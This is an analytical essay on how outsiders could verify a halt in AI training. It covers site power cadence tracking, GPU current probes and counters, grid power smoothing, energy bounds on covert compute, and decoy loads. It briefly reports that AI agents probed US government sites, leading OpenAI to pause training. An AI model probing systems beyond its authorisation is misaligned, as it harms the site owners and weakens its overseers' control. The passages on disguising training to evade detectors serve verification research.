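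The timing would also have made an outside check difficult. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI decided to pause just hours after a company disclosure on September 25. OpenAI says it resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began, so it would be counting from the day of the incident. It announced the restart on October 23, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). Outsiders therefore heard about the pause when it was nearly half over and about the restart three weeks late. To compare the load before and after, they would have had to be recording it already. Such recording may be worth arranging, since OpenAI told Condon's news agency that it expects to "hit pause" again.

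There seems to be no public record of anyone outside OpenAI checking that the training had stopped. On October 22 the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, but they had found these in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by the newsletter writer thezvi. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may see, including source code, training data and monitoring systems. Their stated job is to assess alignment and safeguards, not to confirm pauses, but people with that access could probably confirm a pause far better than anyone using satellite images.

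Without such access, an observer would have to work out what the chips are doing from their electricity use. The second-by-second pattern might show this, but the total won't.

### The rhythm of a training run

Training repeats a cycle, called an iteration, many thousands of times. In each iteration, every chip processes its share of the data and calculates how the model's parameters should change. The chips then exchange results so that they can all make the same update. They draw less power during the exchange because they are mostly waiting. The next iteration can't start until the slowest chip has finished, so the power draw of thousands of chips rises and falls together.

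This regular rise and fall in power is called the iteration cadence. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) use typical values from earlier work on large training runs: a cycle lasts about a second, computing takes up 55–80% of it, and power falls by about 30% during the exchange. At those values, the power draw of a run that peaks at 70 MW would drop by about 21 MW and recover roughly once a second.

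Inference also runs in steps, because a model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. But requests join and leave a server's queue at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. New prompts arrive at random and cause short bursts of extra power use. Nothing synchronizes servers answering different users, so the rises and falls in their power use mostly cancel out.

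Suppose 10,000 chips each swing by 300 W. If they all swing together, the total swings by 3 MW. If they swing independently, the typical variation grows only with the square root of their number, which gives

√10,000 × 300 W = 30 kW,

or 1% as much.

Some inference may have a regular rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues mention bulk jobs, such as running a model on a long list of test questions, and heavily loaded groups of servers that only read prompts. Both could repeat the same synchronized steps.

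### Following a line that wanders

Kimpson and colleagues had no recordings from a real data center, so they simulated them. The length of each training iteration in their model is

Tᵢ = 1 ÷ [f₀ × gᵢ × (1 + ξᵢ)].

Here f₀ is the run's base frequency, between 0.5 and 1.5 cycles per second (Hz), ξᵢ is a random variation of about 10% that changes at every iteration, and gᵢ is a slow drift. Real runs drift because an overheating chip or a congested network link can slow the whole run for tens of seconds to hours. Kimpson and colleagues took the first two terms from an earlier model of training power and added the drift.

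The inference load comes from a model built for the study, with a steady draw of half the peak power, random fluctuations and occasional short bursts. Each simulated site gives 90% of its peak power to one main job. Four small training runs share 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs share the other 5%. The detector must classify the main job as training or inference.

A perfectly regular cycle would appear as a sharp line in a plot of power against frequency, but drift in the cycle's frequency blurs that line. A standard test for a fixed line detected 98% of simulated training runs with no drift, 59% with a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% with a drift of 0.4 Hz.

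Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a line as it moves. It cuts a five-minute recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds each and measures how strong the fluctuations are at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz. Each frequency in each frame gets a contrast score,

L = ln(strength at that frequency ÷ median strength in that frame).

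The tracker then looks for the path through the 36 frames with the highest value of

V = (sum of L along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ 36.

The penalty for moving keeps the tracker from following random spikes. A line 20 times as strong as the median scores ln 20, or about 3, in every frame. If the line shifts by two steps and stays there, following it loses 2 points once and gains about 3 points in each later frame. If an equally strong spike appears two steps away for one frame, moving there and back loses 4 points and gains only about 3, so the best path stays where it is.

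The tracker raises an alarm when V exceeds its value in 99% of the simulated inference recordings, so its false-alarm rate is 1%. At that setting, it detected every training run with a drift of up to 0.4 Hz, 99% with a drift of 0.8 Hz and 96% with 1.5 Hz. A benchmark test that was given the exact statistics of both simulated workloads detected every run, so a better detector could improve on the tracker's results only slightly.

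The weak point is the lack of real data to test the models against. The earlier model could be checked only roughly, against public traces and engineers' experience, because owners don't share facility-scale recordings. Kimpson and colleagues haven't compared their inference model with real traces at all. If real inference is more regular than they assume, the false-alarm rate will be higher than 1%. Even within the simulation, the 1% figure is approximate, because two allowed false alarms in 200 recordings are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3.6%.

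They measured a single A100, an older Nvidia GPU, and found that the cadence changed its draw of about 370 W by only a few watts. This isn't strong evidence against the method, since a lone chip has no other chips to exchange results with. But nobody has yet published a test of the tracker on the signal it is meant to detect.

### How fast the meter has to be

The tracker needs at least two readings a second. At that rate it still detected nearly all the training runs, but at one reading a second it detected 33%, and at one every two seconds it did no better than chance.

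A meter needs at least two readings per cycle to record a cycle at its true frequency. Two readings a second should therefore be enough only for cadences up to 1 Hz, but the simulated runs go up to 1.5 Hz. The tracker still found the faster runs because a cycle too fast for the meter shows up at a lower, false frequency, much as a spinning wheel can seem to turn slowly on film. Many meters filter out these false signals, and one with a sharp filter would need about 3.4 readings a second.

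Each reading also has to cover half a second or less. If a meter averages over a full second, every reading of a one-second cycle includes one complete rise and fall, so the readings are all the same. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32% even at 20 readings a second.

These requirements are modest. Kimpson and colleagues suggest clamping a meter onto a data center's input cable, which would avoid relying on the operator's instruments. At Meta's 150 MW site, 60 power meters would cover every main switchboard. Metering at the switchboards would also help distinguish a training run in one hall from inference in the next.

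The meter must belong to the verifier, and the operator must be unable to tamper with it. It must also sit between the computing hardware and any batteries or other equipment that smooths the load, since smoothing could remove the cadence from the power drawn on the grid side.

### Other machines that keep time

An alarm from the tracker means that something at the site has a cycle like the one in training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five loads that have such a cycle but don't train a model:

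- a repetitive program that has nothing to do with AI
- a power controller that keeps switching up and down
- inference with requests that come in regular waves
- a calculation that works out parameter changes but never applies them
- complete training steps whose results the program throws away

For this test, the detector combined the tracker's score with several other measurements of the power trace. All three versions still classified each of the five loads as training at least 97% of the time.

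The A100's power management produced a cycle that wandered between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz, inside the band that the tracker searches, whenever the chip's load varied. Kimpson and colleagues expect this to matter less at a large site, because the controllers of different chips aren't synchronized. Gravitational-wave researchers have a similar problem with their instruments and keep a catalogue of known false lines. A verifier could make a similar catalogue for each data center, but would need access to the hardware.

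False alarms of this kind would be especially awkward after a halt, because a company that has stopped its AI work might rent its chips to scientists. Many large simulations, including weather models, divide the work among chips that calculate for a while and then exchange results. If each cycle took about a second, the simulation could set off the training alarm even though the company was keeping its promise.

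### Probes on individual chips

A sensor on a single GPU can pick up much finer detail than a meter at the site entrance. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a coil around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current ten million times a second. They collected 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 open language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier first separates AI from non-AI work, then training from inference. It correctly classified 97% of recordings from models it hadn't seen before as training, inference or non-AI.

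Training stands out mainly because it includes a step that inference lacks, in which the chip updates the model's parameters. Memory speed limits this step, so the processor is less busy than during the rest of the work. Gargiulo and Kulp could discard all but one in 256 readings with little effect on the results, but that still leaves about 39,000 readings a second, far more than any facility meter needs to measure the cadence.

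The 97% compares with 55% for a classifier that always answered "training", because training makes up 510 of the 930 recordings. By design, each model contributed 30 recordings of training and ten of inference. Gargiulo and Kulp also report a score that weights the three classes equally, and it is nearly as high, at 0.955 out of 1. Idling was only one of the 25 non-AI workloads, which works out at about ten recordings, so the study contains little evidence on the state that matters most for detecting a halt.

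In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia's GPUs already report, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, so they needed no probe. They read the measurements once a second. Across nine GPU models and about 117 GPU-hours of tests, their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. On types of GPU that weren't in its training data, its accuracy was at least 99.8% in every case.

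One reading a second is too slow for the cadence tracker, but this classifier doesn't depend on the cadence alone. It uses nine signals instead of one, all from a single chip, so neighboring chips don't blur them. It also uses the amount of energy, which is about three times as high per token for training as for inference. That ratio can't be measured from the site's total, because an inference site that handles three times as many tokens as a training site uses just as much electricity.

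The operator controls the software that reads the counters, so Rahman and Tajdari's results hold only if the hardware prevents anyone from altering the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp present their probe as a solution to this problem, but it requires physical access to the GPU and probably inspectors who stay on site.

The third approach checks whether a GPU's present work resembles the work its operator has declared. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the verifier first records the current while the GPU does only the declared work. The detector then raises an alarm if later recordings look different. It needs no examples of training to do this.

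Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by an H200 GPU running a small model. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating tokens and idling. The check flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained hidden training. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was idle for more than eight of those hours. It ran inference for less than half an hour, which is too little to show how often a busy server would cause false alarms.

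Kimpson also tested Gargiulo and Kulp's two published classifiers on his own recordings, and both did poorly. One mistook every window of prompt reading for training. The other made that mistake in only 2.4% of windows, but missed one of the hidden training runs. This happened even though both teams used the same type of GPU, so a score of 97% in one laboratory is weak evidence of how well a classifier will work on another operator's chips. Kimpson's method avoids the problem by recording the reference on the chip it will monitor, but the verifier has to watch the recording being made. When the reference contained training, detection of hidden training fell as low as zero, and no alarm revealed the failure.

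### What hiding costs the operator

All four studies tested training that someone had disguised. The table gives their main results.

| Study | What it measures | Readings per second | Result without disguise | Lowest detection of disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated power of a whole site | 20 (at least 2 needed) | At least 96% of training runs, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute windows, 87% of runs after a day |
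| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current to one GPU | 10 million | 97% accuracy across three classes | 48–88%, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine counters on each GPU | 1 | 98.2% accuracy, training against the rest | 43–87% |
| Kimpson | Current to one GPU | About 200,000 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | 99.9% of five-second windows |

It isn't fair to compare the last row with the others, even though it looks best, because the disguises in Kimpson's study weren't adapted to his detector and didn't include the type that had worked best against the two classifiers. Rahman and Tajdari's lowest figures come from a much harder test, in which the person hiding the training knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. When training ran on several GPUs at once, as any frontier run would, their classifier caught at least 99.6% of the disguised versions.

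Disguising training usually slows it or requires more computing. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. Kimpson and colleagues simulated eight strategies at 46 settings, and the tracker still detected at least 95% of windows at 43 of them. The most effective disguise they found, a variant they added later, hid 73% of windows. It didn't slow the chips, but in small training tests the operator needed 93% more computing to reach the same result, or 81% more after adjusting the training settings to suit the disguise.

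Those tests used a model with 30 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than a frontier model, so the cost at full scale could be quite different. A state with plenty of chips and an urgent reason might still accept paying 81% or 93% more, though that is much higher than the 30% Scher and Thiergart thought a state could afford to pay to scatter a training job over many sites.

A verifier can also watch for longer than five minutes. A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about three false alarms a day if each window counted separately. Kimpson and colleagues combine the windows instead. They calculate p, the share of inference recordings that score at least as high as the window in question, and convert it into

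e = 1 ÷ (2√p).

They then multiply the e values as the windows come in and raise an alarm when the product passes 1,000. A typical inference window, with p at 0.5, has an e of about 0.7, which reduces the product. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 of their comparison recordings has an e of about 35, and two in a row are enough to raise an alarm.

This test raised three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of purely declared work. Among runs with the most effective disguise, it caught 44% within an hour and 87% within a day. Watching for longer than a day wouldn't have caught many more, because the product didn't tend to grow for 25 of the 200 disguised runs.

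### What a missing cadence says about a halt

The studies were all designed to detect training that an operator is hiding. Confirming a halt is harder because it relies on the absence of a signal.

Suppose a company says it has stopped training at a site and now runs only inference there, and an observer thinks the claim equally likely to be true or false. If the company isn't disguising anything, the tracker would miss a continuing training run in at most about 4% of windows, and it raises no alarm in 99% of windows when there is no run. One window without an alarm therefore raises the odds that the claim is true to about 25 to 1 (99% ÷ 4%). If the company might be using the best available disguise, one such window hardly changes the odds, because the tracker would raise no alarm 73% of the time even if training continued. A whole day without an alarm would raise the odds to about 8 to 1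 (99.9% ÷ 13%), and a year without one wouldn't raise them much further.

That is useful evidence, particularly for an honest company that wants to be believed, but it covers only a large, synchronized run. Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold with small training runs in the background, so some training could be under way without setting off the alarm. At the 100 MW example site, which has more than 100,000 H100s, each of the four background runs would use about 1,400 chips. At the chip speed the draft treaty assumes, one of these runs would pass the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over eight days. The tracker also can't measure how large a run is, and Kimpson and colleagues warn that the site's total energy use would set only a weak limit on hidden computation.

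The training that OpenAI paused and then resumed on October 1 was reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and whatever worked is reinforced. Making those attempts is a form of inference and can take up much of the run. The power pattern may therefore look like ordinary inference for long stretches, with updates that come less regularly than once a second. None of the four studies lists reinforcement learning among the ordinary training it tested, so their detection rates may not apply to the kind of training that OpenAI paused.

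The cadence tracker can't detect a halt of inference, because neither a busy inference site nor an idle one produces a steady line for it to find. It also wouldn't register a change in the site's total power use, because it compares each frequency only with the others in the same frame.

The table lists what each kind of measurement should show for four possible changes, based on how the methods work. The studies have tested only some of these predictions.

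| Change at the site | Total power | Cadence tracker | Classifier on each GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training stops and inference takes over | Little change | Line disappears | Training becomes inference |
| Training stops and the machines idle | Falls by half to four fifths | Line disappears | Training becomes non-AI |
| Inference stops and the machines idle | Falls by half to four fifths | No line before or after | Inference becomes non-AI |
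| Inference stops and non-AI work takes over | May hardly change | A false line may appear | Inference becomes non-AI |

An ordinary electricity meter is the best of the three for detecting that a site has stopped inference and gone idle. If the site switches to other work instead, only sensors on individual GPUs could reveal the change. Of the methods that use these sensors, Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier is the most relevant, because it separates inference from non-AI work. Rahman and Tajdari's 98.2% figure is for distinguishing training from everything else, so an inference site and an idle site would both count as "not training".

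Kimpson's approach seems the most natural way to check a declared halt. The operator would declare that the machines are idle, and the verifier would record their power use for a few days while witnessing that they are idle. Any other workload would then raise an alarm, whether training, inference or a weather model. Kimpson hasn't tested this, as each of his four reference recordings included inference.

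There is some reason to think it would work. When the reference contained only token generation, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle, so the probe's readings clearly differ between the two states. But idling was less consistent from day to day than token generation. The check wrongly flagged 0.1% of idle windows one day and 9% the next. Kimpson's equipment may also have distorted the measurements of an idle chip's very small currents, since it had no filter to remove frequencies too high for it to record.

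The coil in both probe studies responds only to changes in current, so it misses the simplest difference between an idle GPU and a busy one, which is the steady level of power each draws. Adding a basic power meter would be an obvious improvement.

Coverage is the larger obstacle, because the example site would need more than 100,000 probes to monitor every GPU. Inspectors could monitor a random sample instead. If 1% of the GPUs were doing hidden work, a sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, by the formula for random satellite images. The operator must not know which GPUs have working probes, or it could keep the hidden work away from them.

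### Why satellites and hourly load data miss the cadence

A satellite photograph captures a single moment, while the tracker needs several minutes of readings. Watching for longer wouldn't help, because a satellite measures the heat of the cooling equipment, not the chips. The air handling that Chaudhary and colleagues modeled responds over about a minute, so it would pass on only about 0.3% of the size of a one-second power swing. If a site's exhaust is 12 °C warmer than the outdoor air, a 30% swing at that speed would change the temperature by 3.6 °C at the chips but by about 0.01 °C at the coolers, far too little for a thermal satellite to detect.

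Published load data loses the cadence through averaging. When a meter averages over τ seconds, the share of a cycle with frequency f that survives is at most

1 ÷ (π × f × τ).

A 21 MW swing once a second changes a five-minute average by at most about 22 kW and an hourly average by less than 2 kW, far too little to notice in a region's load. Even perfect hourly readings from the site's own meter would not reveal the swing, because each reading averages 3,600 rises and falls.

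A utility could record the cadence, because it already has a meter at the site and the swings are large enough that grid operators treat them as an engineering problem. It would need to save several readings a second, far more than billing requires.

The sensors that energy traders place near transmission lines currently report about once a minute, but the magnetic field around a line follows the current almost instantly. On a 230 kV line, a 21 MW swing changes the current by about 53 amperes, roughly a fifth of what the example site draws at 100 MW. A sensor that took a few readings a second might detect a training run from outside the fence if the line served no other large customers and no batteries smoothed the load. None of the four studies tried this, and a rival government would still have to get a sensor close to the line.

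## Machines that are powered but not doing AI work

A data center can draw a lot of power without training models or answering requests, often for ordinary reasons such as keeping servers ready or protecting the grid from sudden swings. An observer who treats high power use as proof that an operator broke a promise to stop AI work will therefore accuse some honest operators. Low power use can also mislead, because a site that draws only what idle machines might draw could still be doing some hidden work, and a recent study calculated how much.

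### Standby and testing

People expect a chatbot to answer quickly, so operators keep more servers ready than they usually need. Vercellino and colleagues simulated an inference site that reserves servers for each service and spreads requests among them to keep delays below a limit. After a halt, an operator who hopes to restart quickly may leave its models loaded, which keeps the GPUs above their lowest power level.

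The servers' CPUs also draw power when idle. At the national laboratory, they drew 64.1 W when idle and 338.6 W in a stress test, so they idled at 19% of full power, compared with about 10% for the H100s. A site with more CPUs per GPU will therefore idle at a higher share of its full power. An observer can't apply one site's idle figure to another site with a different mix of equipment.

Testing can use more power than AI work. The laboratory stress-tested the GPUs with HPL, a standard supercomputer benchmark that solves a huge set of linear equations. Together with a similar test of the processors, this brought the servers to about 98% of their rated power. At the 100 MW example site, that would be 98 MW of IT power, compared with 73 to 80 MW when every server is busy with typical AI jobs. Engineers run such tests when they install or repair equipment, so a halted site under maintenance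 could look busier than it did before the halt.

### Smoothing the load for the grid

Power smoothing is a less familiar reason for a high, flat load. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), written by staff of Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, explains why companies want it and includes power readings from a large training job.

A training run on tens of thousands of GPUs can make a whole site's power draw swing by tens of megawatts during each iteration, because each GPU may drop from near its rated power to near idle. In the recorded job, most of the fluctuation was between 0.2 and 3 cycles per second.

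Parts of the grid have natural frequencies, and a load that fluctuates at one of them can build up a large oscillation, as small pushes do on a playground swing. Long transmission lines can resonate below one cycle per second, and neighboring generators can resonate between about 1 and 2.5. The shafts of large turbines twist back and forth at about seven cycles per second and above, and prolonged twisting can crack them. In January 2019 an unstable generating unit in Florida, swinging by about 200 MW, set off oscillations that stopped only when operators took it out of service. Choukse and colleagues warn that a large training job could swing by much more.

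Power plants can take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to Nvidia, and a sudden drop leaves them with surplus power, as happened in Northern Virginia. Utilities can therefore limit how fast a site's load rises or falls and how much it may vary within a second. They also compare planned with actual use every 5 to 15 minutes, and may fine a customer whose use differs too much from its plan.

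Choukse and colleagues tested or simulated three ways to smooth the load. In the simplest, a program called Firefly monitors each GPU and runs matrix multiplications as filler whenever the GPU's activity drops. Firefly could hold a GPU at up to 100% of its rated power while slowing the real work by less than 5%, but reading the GPU's power every millisecond kept many processor cores busy.

Nvidia's GB200 can do something similar in hardware. The operator sets a minimum power level, limits on how fast power may rise and fall, and a "stop delay", the time the GPU stays at the minimum after its work runs out. The minimum can be as high as 90% of rated power. In a simulation based on the recorded job, that setting raised total energy use by 10.5%.

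Batteries or other storage in the racks waste much less energy. They charge while the GPUs exchange results and discharge while the GPUs compute, so the site's draw from the grid stays nearly level. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining rack storage with smoothing on the GPUs, because storage large enough to cover the start and end of a whole job would be expensive and rarely needed.

### What smoothing hides from an outside meter

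The stop delay matters most when work stops. If the H100 servers at the example site had the GB200's feature, set to its highest minimum, each server would draw about 2,650 W, or 75% of its rating, when the work ran out. The site would draw 75 MW of IT power with no jobs running, which is within the range for a site full of AI jobs.

Choukse and colleagues don't say how long the delay usually lasts, but a long one wastes energy, so an honest operator has reason to keep it short. Once training has stopped, there are also no power swings left to smooth. Smoothing is therefore a good explanation for a load that takes minutes, or perhaps an hour or two, to wind down, but a poor one for a load that is still high a week later.

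Smoothing also weakens the iteration cadence, which could otherwise reveal a training run to an outside meter. When Kimpson and colleagues simulated the cadence tracker, equipment that removed half the swing near the cadence reduced detection by at most two percentage points, but removing 90% to 100% of it at 1.0 to 1.2 cycles per second cut detection to between 45% and 63%. They didn't simulate storage large enough to flatten the load completely, but they accept that it would erase the signal from the grid side.

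A meter between the storage and the chips would avoid the problem. A meter on the storage itself would also work, because the storage has to charge and discharge in time with the swings to cancel them. Either meter is easy to arrange if the batteries serve a whole building. But Choukse and colleagues consider the rack the best place for storage, partly because the power there is already direct current. A verifier would then need meters inside the racks, which requires much more access than one meter at the fence.

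Smoothing could help verification in one respect. Choukse and colleagues recommend that operators continuously monitor power across the data center for dangerous frequencies, and such a system would already record the cadence. A verifier couldn't simply trust recordings that the operator controls, but the need to protect the grid gives operators a reason to install suitable sensors before any treaty requires them.

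### One power reading, many amounts of computing

Even a perfect meter with no batteries in the way leaves a more basic uncertainty. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, asked how much hidden work a chip could do without its energy use looking suspicious. They start from a simple model:

power = (energy per operation × operations per second) + overhead.

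Overhead is the power a chip draws when it isn't computing. The energy per operation varies enormously, so a verifier can't get the number of operations by subtracting the overhead and dividing the rest by a fixed amount. The energy depends on the voltage, the number format and the data. Simple number formats need less circuitry than precise ones, and a circuit uses less energy when the data make fewer of its bits flip between 0 and 1.

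On a single A100, the energy for one operation in a matrix multiplication ranged from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so one joule could power anywhere from 51 billion to 1.27 trillion operations. The number format alone changed the energy per operation by a factor of 13.5, and the data values changed it by a factor of 1.9. Where the data sat in memory changed it by only 4%, though this would probably matter more for work that depends on memory speed. Kimpson and colleagues couldn't control the chip's clock speed, so they used physics to estimate the effect of voltage, a factor of about 1.5.

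They assume that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really ran. The verifier raises an alarm only if the measured energy exceeds the most the declared work could have used. If the work used less than that maximum, the difference could have powered covert compute.

### The energy limit and the capacity limit

The result, β, is the most hidden work that the verifier can't rule out. It is a fraction of the operations that the chip could do in the same time at its peak speed, in the declared number format. The energy limit is

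β_energy = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔP₀ ÷ (r_hidden × F_max).

Here h is the share of the chip's peak capacity that the declared work uses. The terms r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. ΔP₀ is the uncertainty in overhead power, and F_max is the peak speed.

If the verifier can check that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, the measured values are 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules for declared operations and 0.51 for hidden ones. The overhead is uncertain by 41.2 W, and the peak speed is 312 trillion operations a second. The formula becomes

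β_energy ≈ 2.14h + 0.26.

More declared work provides more cover because the verifier has to allow for more uncertainty in its cost. But it also leaves less time for anything else. An A100 can do 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the capacity limit is

β_capacity = 2 × (1 − h).

The true maximum can't exceed the smaller of the two limits. When the declared work uses 20% of the chip's capacity, the energy limit is 0.69 and the capacity limit is 1.6, so energy is the constraint. At 80%, the energy limit rises to 1.97, but the capacity limit falls to 0.4 and becomes the constraint. The worst case is at 42%, where both limits are 1.16.

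A value above 1 means the meter readings can't rule out that the chip did more hidden operations than the number of declared operations it could have done in the whole period. This is possible because hidden 8-bit operations run twice as fast as the 16-bit operations in the denominator.

### How much a real chip hid

The 1.16 figure is an upper limit because it assumes that the declared work, the overhead and the hidden work all favor a cheat as much as possible at the same time. To see how close a real chip could get to this limit, Kimpson and colleagues did pairs of ten-second runs on another A100. Both runs in a pair did the same amount of declared work, but one also did hidden work. A run passed if its energy use stayed within three standard deviations of the honest average.

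The largest hidden load that passed was 0.41 of the chip's peak capacity, in a test where the declared work used about 22%. The formula allows 0.72 at that level. The real maximum over all levels of declared work is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16.

Neither number is very informative about useful AI work. The 0.51 picojoules comes from multiplying zeros, which computes nothing, and the hidden operations in the 0.41 test used about the same energy each, 0.54 picojoules. Kimpson and colleagues also measured a layer of a real language model, converted mostly to 8-bit numbers, as it processed real text. It used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation. At that rate, the energy used to reach 0.41 would be enough for only about 0.09.

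The verifier can also lower the limit with more checks, each added to the ones before it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Largest hidden work that power can't rule out |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 |
| The cost of the declared work, from running it again on trusted chips | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the measured language-model layer | 0.071 |
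| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was not that of a cold chip | 0.059 |

The limit drops to 0.34 only if the verifier knows the clock speed at which the operator ran the work, and Kimpson and colleagues say nobody has a deployable way to check that. Without the clock speed, rerunning the work leaves the limit at about 1. The 0.34 figure also depends on the assumption that the verifier's chips and the operator's differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. Four A100s of the same model were within 2% to 3% of each other, but nobody has measured the gap between chips of different generations.

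The 0.059 figure is therefore a good guide to how much extra access could help, but a verifier couldn't rely on it today. The threshold for hidden work also depends on an assumption about what the operator wants, since less demanding kinds of useful computing may exist.

### Applying the limit to a halt

Kimpson and colleagues don't apply their formula to a declared halt, but the extra step is simple. After a halt the declared work is zero, so h is 0 and the first term disappears. Only the uncertainty in overhead power is left:

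β_halt = ΔP₀ ÷ (r_hidden × F_max) = 41.2 W ÷ 159 W ≈ 0.26.

The least energy-intensive hidden operations would add 159 W at 312 trillion operations per second. The capacity limit is 2 when the chip is running nothing else, so it has no effect.

A halt that leaves the machines idle is thus easier to check than ordinary operation, because the verifier doesn't have to trust a declaration of how much work ran or know how fast the chip ran it. That advantage disappears if the operator fills the machines with scientific computing, because the declared work is then above zero again. The limit could be as high as 1.16 if the computing resembles the work in the study.

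The 41.2 W range probably overstates the uncertainty in idle power during a long halt. The lowest reading, 62.9 W, came from a cold chip with no program loaded. The highest, 96.2 W, came immediately after heavy computing. A 5% allowance for meter error makes up the rest of the range. The chip that drew 96.2 W had fallen to 76.5 W by the fifth reading, and a chip that had been idle for a week wouldn't still be cooling down. Using the typical reading for each idle state reduces the uncertainty to 23.9 W and the limit to 0.15.

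If hidden work has to use as much energy per operation as the language-model layer, the limits fall to 0.052 and 0.030. Even 0.052 could matter at a large site. Across 100,000 A100s, an uncertainty of 41.2 W each adds up to about 4.1 MW. A busy A100 draws about 370 W, roughly 300 W more than an idle one, so 4.1 MW could keep more than 13,000 of them fully busy. At 2.53 picojoules per operation, 4.1 MW would be enough to do 10²⁴ operations, the size of a training run banned by the draft treaty, in about a week.

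This is only a rough guide to a whole site. Kimpson and colleagues measured individual chips of one model and left the calculation for many chips as an open problem. A site meter also measures the power used by processors, network equipment and cooling, and uncertainty about that power would raise the limit.

Suppose the observer has no meter and has to estimate power from satellite images, with the same factor-of-two error that Epoch AI allows for cooling capacity. An idle chip that draws 96 W might appear to draw 192 W, so the observer has to accept estimates up to 192 W. But a chip that draws 385 W could also appear to draw 192 W. The uncertainty is then 385 − 63 = 322 W, which gives an energy limit just above 2. That exceeds the capacity limit, so the estimate can't rule anything out. A fully busy A100 draws about 370 W, so it could pass as idle.

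With a twofold error, the example site could appear to draw 88 MW when it is idling at 44 MW, and 50 MW when it is doing AI work at 100 MW. An error factor of 1.4, which is closer to Epoch AI's usual performance, would narrowly separate the two cases, but a partly busy site could still be mistaken for an idle one.

| How the observer measures overhead | Uncertainty per chip | Limit with the cheapest operations | Limit with language-model work |
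|---|---|---|---|
| Meter, with the idle state known | 8.5 W | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Meter, typical idle readings | 23.9 W | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| Meter, full range of idle readings | 41.2 W | 0.26 | 0.05 |
| Satellite estimate, within a factor of 1.4 | 126 W | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| Satellite estimate, within a factor of two | 322 W | 2 (no constraint) | 0.41 (no constraint) |

The satellite rows use an error range for estimates of capacity, because nobody has published one for estimates of the power a site is drawing. Comparing a site with its own earlier images would remove some of that error.

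A witnessed idle reading could cut the limit to a fifth of its value for the full range of idle readings. The first row shows this case, in which the verifier knows exactly how much power an idle chip at the site draws and only the 5% meter error remains.

### A stopped site that looks busy

An operator who has stopped AI work might want the site to look as if it is still running. Running a 100 MW decoy load for a 730-hour month takes 73,000 MWh, which costs about $5.8 million at an assumed price of $80 per MWh, $3.7 million at $50, or $8.8 million at $120. If the machines would otherwise have idled at 35 MW, the extra cost at $80 is only $3.8 million, because the operator would have paid for the idle power anyway.

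The electricity for a decoy costs little compared with the site. At the price per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Eagle Mountain, a site with 100 MW of IT power costs about $3.8 billion, or about $63 million a month over five years, a typical GPU lifetime according to Choukse and colleagues. An operator who can afford to leave the chips without useful work can probably afford the electricity too.

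A company might keep its machines drawing power to hide a pause from competitors or investors, and a government might do so to convince a rival that the government's own AI program is still running. An operator might also keep the load up without meaning to deceive anyone. If its utility charges penalties for using less power than planned, wasting electricity for a few days might cost less than the penalty.

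A decoy makes much less sense after a public promise to halt, because a high load could then bring inspections or sanctions. A decoy is more likely during an unannounced pause.

Neither a power meter nor a thermal camera would expose the decoy, because the power and heat are real. The formula for hidden work can't help either, since it assumes that the declared work ran. Kimpson and colleagues point out that a power meter alone can't confirm that it did.

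Network traffic would be more informative at an inference site than at a training site. Inference answers have to reach users, so a full electrical load with almost no data leaving the building would be suspicious. Demand for inference also usually rises and falls over the day. A training site can run for weeks with little outside traffic, so low traffic there is much weaker evidence that AI work has stopped.

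Real training draws power unevenly. When Vercellino and colleagues trained an image model on 16 servers, power use varied between about 12 and 48 kW, as quieter periods alternated with short, intense bursts of computing to generate test images. Large jobs also pause to save their progress or recover from failures. A perfectly steady load would therefore be a reason to investigate, though an honest operator with good power smoothing might also produce one.

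A verifier with access to the chips could learn more than from satellite and power data alone. Probes on individual GPUs could help show whether the load is AI work. The verifier could also request the code and data for a random sample of the declared work and rerun it. If the results matched, the work was probably real. An operator running a decoy would have no results to hand over for the month being checked, even if its power use looked like that of AI work.
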